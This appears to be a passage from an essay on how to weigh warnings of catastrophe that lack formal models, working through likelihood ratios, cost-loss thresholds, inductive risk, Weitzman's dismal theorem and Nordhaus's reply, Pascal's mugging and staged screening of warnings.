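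The model that economists published in 1989 shows what this reply leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each industry has 100 workers, and that each worker using traditional methods makes one unit a day, which sells for a day's wage. A modern factory needs 30 workers to operate at all, plus one more for every two units it makes a day. It has to pay higher wages to attract workers, but it would lose customers to traditional producers if it raised its price. A factory that opens alone sells 100 units and employs 80 workers, so it profits only if it pays less than 1.25 times the traditional wage. If every industry modernises at once, the 100 workers in each make 140 units, and people's higher incomes pay for the extra goods. Each factory can then afford up to 1.4 times the traditional wage. If workers want 1.3 times, no firm will modernise alone, although all would profit from modernising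 together.

So economists recovered the old idea, and Krugman tells a similar story about the weather. Folk wisdom held that certain clouds come before storms. Nineteenth-century meteorologists discovered that storm winds blow in a circle, concentrated on wind and air pressure, and mostly stopped looking at the sky. In 1919 Norwegian scientists showed that the shape and height of clouds do reveal an approaching storm. Krugman advises economists to look for such ideas among people who don't write models, but admits he can't think of any.

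Krugman has less sympathy for the development economist Albert Hirschman, who gave up trying to formalise his ideas and encouraged others to do the same. He argues that ideas nobody turns into a model soon lose their influence, because other people cannot reproduce or teach them. People who give warnings therefore have a practical reason to keep working on a model, even if their listeners ought not to wait for it.

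How much a missing model should count depends on effort as well as technique. Suppose that a determined attempt produces a model 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not, and that without an attempt there is never a model. If researchers have made such an attempt for only one warning in ten, the ratio of the chance of having no model if the danger is real to the chance if it is not is 0.92/0.99, or 0.93, and the official's 5% falls to 4.7%. If they have made one for nine in ten, the ratio is 0.28/0.91, or 0.31, and the 5% falls to 1.6%. Cowen's twenty years without a model of AI extinction would therefore count for much more if hundreds of economists had spent them trying to build one. As more economists take up the subject, continued failure will become stronger evidence against the warning.

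### The cost-loss threshold and the value of an inquiry

Deciding what to do requires comparing the probability of a loss with the cost-loss threshold. If a loss of L has probability p, the average loss without a precaution is pL. A fully effective precaution that costs C is therefore worth taking when p is greater than the threshold, C/L.

If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 100, the threshold is 1%. The warning from the new field, at 4.5%, is well above it. The warning from the mature field, at 0.65%, is below it, although both began at 5% and neither has a model. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%, but neither result changes. In the new field, a missing model is only weak evidence against a warning, but it can still decide a close case. A warning there that started at 1.1% would end just below 1%.

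The official was right to refuse the precaution, but the warning from the mature field may still deserve an inquiry. If he ignores it, the average loss is 0.65% of 100, or 0.65. If a study could establish for certain whether the danger is real, he would buy the precaution only when he needed it, at an average cost of less than 0.01. The study is therefore worth almost 0.65, about two-thirds of the price of the precaution.

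Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one detects a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. A positive result would lift the probability from 0.65% to 5%, enough to justify the precaution. With false alarms and missed dangers taken into account, the study is still worth about 0.42, so he should order it if it costs 0.05.

For the warning from the new field, a perfect study is worth even more, about 0.96, because it would usually spare him a precaution he did not need. All of these figures assume that the answer arrives before the danger does and that he will act on it, since a study that could not change what he does has no value in this calculation.

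### When a qualitative argument is evidence

For most of the warnings in question, the 5% comes largely from an argument in words. Such an argument is evidence only if it would be harder to make for a danger that is not real. Suppose every real danger has a persuasive essay about it. If a clever writer could produce an equally persuasive essay for nine out of ten imaginary dangers, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and the essay is very weak evidence. If he could do it for only one in five, the ratio is 5.

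A reader can therefore look for qualities in a warning that are hard to fake. The least demanding is a stated mechanism. Teller could name a reaction that might burn the air, but Bridgman could not name one that might burn the sea. Inventive people can think of a mechanism for almost anything, so stating one is useful mainly because it gives other people something to check.

An argument whose premises can be checked separately is harder to fake, because it has to pass checks by people who know about different things. An agronomist, for example, could have challenged Ehrlich's forecast of famine without knowing anything about population. Suppose an argument has five premises, and each has a 95% chance of passing its check if the danger is real and a 70% chance if it is not. If the checks are independent, all five premises pass 77% of the time if the danger is real and 17% of the time if it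 is not, a ratio of about 4.6.

Independent support means evidence that would probably have come out differently if the warning were wrong, and that relies on different data and people. The sand layers Okamura cited supported the fear of a large tsunami near Fukushima without depending on the shape of the plate boundary, the basis of the 2002 assessment. A long list of signatures adds much less if everyone on it read the same report.

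The most useful thing a warning can contain is a prediction that could fail. Mercer wrote in 1978 that the northernmost ice shelves of the Antarctic Peninsula would break up first. Suppose this had a 70% chance of happening if he was right about the ice and a 20% chance if he was wrong. The prediction's success would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.5. That would raise the probability that a warning is right from 4.5% to 14%, which more than makes up for a missing model in a new field. The prediction must also be one that sceptics would not have made. Growth until 2020 was poor evidence for *The Limits to Growth*, because nearly everybody expected it.

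These tests require judgement, so two careful readers may score the same argument differently. Skilled writers can also learn to imitate a careful argument. But a formal model protects against this less than it seems to, because a skilled modeller can choose inputs that produce the desired result.

### Inductive risk

If the evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be, somebody has to judge how bad each mistake is. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid making this judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on the consequences of being wrong. Rudner gave the example that we should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call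 the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

The same reasoning applies to calling something dangerous. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, a scientist should call something dangerous once the probability that it is exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, he should wait for 50%. An expert who refuses to call a danger real until someone has modelled it has made a judgement about which mistake is worse, though he may think he is only being rigorous.

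Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. One finding may inform many decisions, and a scientist cannot know them all. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so no single standard for accepting that it is safe would suit both. At Fukushima, a seismologist who reports a 6% chance of a tsunami earthquake over 30 years lets the plant's owner decide separately about a generator and a shutdown. If he has to say only whether the earthquake is credible, he makes both decisions at once.

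Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports 6% has accepted the claim that the probability is 6%, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey thought having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a statement about it. He may be right in principle, but scientists still make many smaller decisions in arriving at the probabilities they publish.

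In 2000 Heather Douglas used studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, to show that a reported number can depend on a judgement about whether it is worse to overstate a danger or understate it. Researchers had fed dioxin to rats, and pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers. Over the following years other pathologists re-examined the same slides and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. In practice nobody carries a separate probability for every slide through to the final report, so the judgement is made before the number is reported.

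Jeffrey's division of labour remains a good aim, because officials should not have to guess how cautious an expert has been on their behalf. Douglas argues that experts have to disclose their important choices along with the probability, and preferably show how the answer changes if they choose differently. This also applies to experts who use formal models, as the economics of climate change shows.

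### Economic climate models

Cowen praised climate research for having models that anyone can inspect, and physicists have good models of the warming itself. To decide how much to spend on preventing it, economists use integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of economic growth. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that these models are "close to useless" for analysing policy.

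One of his complaints is that some inputs are arbitrary but have huge effects. The best example is the discount rate, which reduces the value of future losses by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A loss of $1 trillion in 200 years is worth about $137 billion today at a rate of 1% a year, but only about $58 million at 5%. An economist who changes this number can make a distant catastrophe look important or negligible without learning anything about the climate.

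Pindyck also objects that the equations for damage have no basis in theory or data. Economists have some evidence about warming of 2 or 3 °C and extend a curve from there. Suppose the economy loses 2% of its output at 2.5 °C. If the curve divides output by 1 + aT², where T is the warming, the loss at 10 °C is 25%. If it uses T⁴ instead, with a smaller a so that the loss at 2.5 °C is still 2%, the loss at 10 °C is 84%. Economists cannot tell which curve is right from evidence at 2.5 °C.

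Pindyck's most important complaint is that we can learn nothing from the models about the chance of a catastrophe, which he thinks matters most for the social cost of carbon. A passage in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* describes two kinds of catastrophe he has in mind: the temperature could rise much more than expected, or a moderate rise could do much more economic damage than expected. Modelers often respond to such uncertainty by giving each unknown input a range of values and running the model thousands of times. Pindyck argues that this "would buy us nothing". If nobody knows the shape of the damage curve, the range is also a guess, and running the model thousands of times only makes that guess look like a result.

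He would prefer a simpler, more transparent method, and later tried one himself. He asked several hundred economists and climate scientists how likely they thought very large losses were, and based his calculations on their answers. As with all such surveys, the experts may have no good basis for their opinions. But readers can see that the numbers are opinions, whereas they may not realise how much a figure from an integrated assessment model depends on the modellers' assumptions.

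Pindyck mainly warns that officials who require a model may get one that omits the danger, and then stop worrying. A strict screen tries to prevent the opposite mistake, which is taking an unfounded warning seriously. He does not conclude that governments should wait for better models. The models still have some use, since critics can find the arbitrary inputs only because economists wrote them down.

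### Weitzman's result on extreme outcomes

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) used a formal model to argue that ignorance about extreme outcomes is a reason to give them more weight. He treated future living standards as uncertain and worked out how much people today should give up to make the future a little richer.

The key step is to treat the spread of possible outcomes as uncertain. If economists knew the spread exactly, and outcomes followed the bell-shaped normal curve, a result five standard deviations below the average would have a chance of about one in 3.5 million. But they have to estimate the spread from past experience, which includes few catastrophes or none, and the true spread may be wider than their estimate. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a curve called Student's t, which has more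 probability at the extremes. If the estimate comes from ten past observations, the chance of a result that bad rises to about one in 3,700.

The other half of the argument is that extreme losses matter out of proportion to their size, because an extra dollar is worth more to someone very poor. Under a common assumption, it is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth. Consumption could fall further, from a hundredth of today's level to a ten-thousandth, and then to a hundred-millionth. With ten observations, once losses are large enough, each step in this series makes the outcome about 2,000 times less likely. But the value of an extra dollar rises by a factor of 100 in the step from a tenth to a hundredth, 10,000 in the next step and 100 million in the one after that. Because this value eventually rises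 faster than the probability falls, the average value of an extra dollar is infinite.

Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". More data does not remove the problem, since any finite number of observations leaves some doubt about the spread. He didn't think that society should pay an infinite price, so he set a lowest possible level of consumption, which depends on how much people value the survival of civilisation. The amount society should pay then depends heavily on that value. His formula implies that people should give up a third of their consumption to prevent a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, if survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption to each person, roughly what economists estimate for an individual life. If it is worth 1,000 times, they should give up 83%.

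Economists often exclude outcomes below some small probability as too speculative. Weitzman objected that this sets an unknown number to exactly zero, and that any cut-off is arbitrary. He argued that, other things being equal, the vaguer a tiny probability is, the less safely we can ignore it. People who give a speculative warning no weight until someone can make it precise are doing the reverse.

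He applied the idea to the climate by combining 22 studies of how much the earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and adding an allowance for gases that warmer soils would release. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming over roughly two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, and called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They now look too high. In 2021 the IPCC judged that a doubling would very likely warm the earth by 2 to 5 °C, although that range does not include all the slow releases of gas that worried him.

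### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus, who had criticized the 1970s world models, accepted the theorem's mathematics in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) but thought it needed very strong assumptions. One is that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under this assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all life, even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus considered this unrealistic because societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

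Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* recounts his point that the US government was spending only about $4 million a year on tracking asteroids. That may have been too little. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs comes about once in 100 million years. If it killed all 330 million Americans, and each life is valued at $10 million, the average annual loss is about $33 million, so a larger programme could have been worthwhile without assigning infinite value to any outcome. NASA has since spent far more, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to change its orbit.

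The theorem also needs extreme losses to be likely enough. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Deep falls were surprisingly common, mostly because of wars and commodity prices, but the largest were rare enough to keep the average loss finite, unless people dislike risk much more than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence about national disasters but weaker evidence about a global one, because a ruined country can get food, loans and machinery from countries that are still working.

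Nordhaus also tried to set an upper limit on the possible warming. Antarctic ice cores show that carbon dioxide and temperature rose and fell together over 400,000 years. Part of the reason is that warming releases carbon dioxide, so attributing the entire connection to carbon dioxide exaggerates its effect. The exaggerated figure can serve as that limit, and he suggested ruling out anything above about 12 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already answered that even a firm limit on temperature would leave the damage at high temperatures almost completely unknown. This seems right, and it moves the disagreement from physics to the damage curves that Pindyck criticised.

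Nordhaus found a simpler mistake in the climate figures. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, the small one will have a very high upper limit, and the average of the two limits will be far above the limit implied by all the data together.

His most practical objection is that the theorem contains no policies. Even a terrible danger gives us no reason to spend money if nothing we can buy would reduce it. He suggested testing whether extreme events should affect a decision by extending the analysis to rarer and rarer ones. For example, a planner deciding how far from a fault to build might consider the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the recommended distance levels off, the planner can stop. If it keeps growing, the extremes determine the answer, and the planner cannot justify a cut-off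 by saying that they are too rare to matter.

Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case where the theorem fully applies, but that extreme events are sometimes so important that economists must take care to include them. Despite their dispute, the two men therefore agreed that an imprecise probability should not count as zero, and neither could use the theorem to work out the right amount to spend.

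### Pascal's mugging and limited attention

The asteroid example resembles a puzzle that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and named Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your money and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If he names a large enough number, the expected harm from refusing seems to outweigh the loss of your money.

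The strongest objection to relaxing a screen is that, under the cost-loss threshold, people can make a weak warning pass by describing a larger loss. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and officials value each life at $10 million. A warning of 1,000 deaths passes if its probability is above 10%. With the same evidence, the claimant could lower that threshold to one in 10,000 by saying that a million people will die, or to one in 80 million by saying that all 8 billion will. Thousands of people could make such claims, and an institution that responded to all of them would have no time for anything else.

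Requiring a formal model does not solve this problem, because anyone can put an enormous loss into an equation as easily as into an essay. The dismal theorem is a formal model, and without a lower limit on consumption it implies that any price is worth paying to avoid a sufficiently bad outcome.

A better defence begins with the probability. The number of deaths someone claims is not evidence that they will happen, and larger disasters are generally rarer than smaller ones. If a disaster ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely, the claimant gains nothing by exaggerating. Nobody can prove that this holds for every danger, but a listener should at least ask what makes the larger claim as credible as the smaller one. The mugger offers no checkable mechanism, independent support or prediction, so his threat is about as likely to be true as the opposite claim, that paying him will cause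 the deaths. Real precautions raise the same issue in a milder form. Weitzman asked how the extreme risks of climate change compare with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and engineering the climate.

When officials choose which warnings to examine, it also helps to count only people who are alive. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, mentions an estimate that a billion billion people might yet live for every person who has ever lived. If the calculation includes them, almost any precaution looks justified at almost any probability of catastrophe. Leigh thinks that future lives matter, but he points out that Jones's case for large spending on AI safety does not depend on them. An official can leave future generations out and still find plenty of warnings worth examining.

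Institutions have too little attention to study every warning in depth, so they need to screen them, but they can do so in stages. If 1,000 warnings arrive in a year, reading each for half an hour takes about 63 working days. If the best 100 then get a week each, and the best five of those get 100 days each, the total is about 1,060 days, or a year's work for five people. Studying all 1,000 for 100 days each would take about 450 people. In the early stages, reviewers can ask whether a warning has a mechanism and premises that somebody could check. A formal model becomes a more reasonable request later, when the institution can help to build it and is considering whether to restrict something valuable.

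Choosing the best five will still involve arguments in words. Weitzman accepted that his theorem might also apply to catastrophes other than climate change, and he had to use such arguments to compare them. He thought genetically modified crops were less worrying than climate change, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and wild plants are the survivors. He thought the same of asteroids, because astronomers know something about their orbits and how often they have hit the earth. But he could find no precedent for adding so much carbon dioxide to the air so fast. He described his ranking as perhaps "little more than raw intuition", but he gave reasons that a botanist or an astronomer could dispute.

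Graded responses have risks. The public may take an official inquiry as a sign that the danger is real, and a persistent claimant may use it to press for a stronger response. An institution can also leave an awkward warning in the study stage for years, as TEPCO did. The institution can limit these problems by announcing at the start when the inquiry will end and which findings would lead to precautions or close the case.
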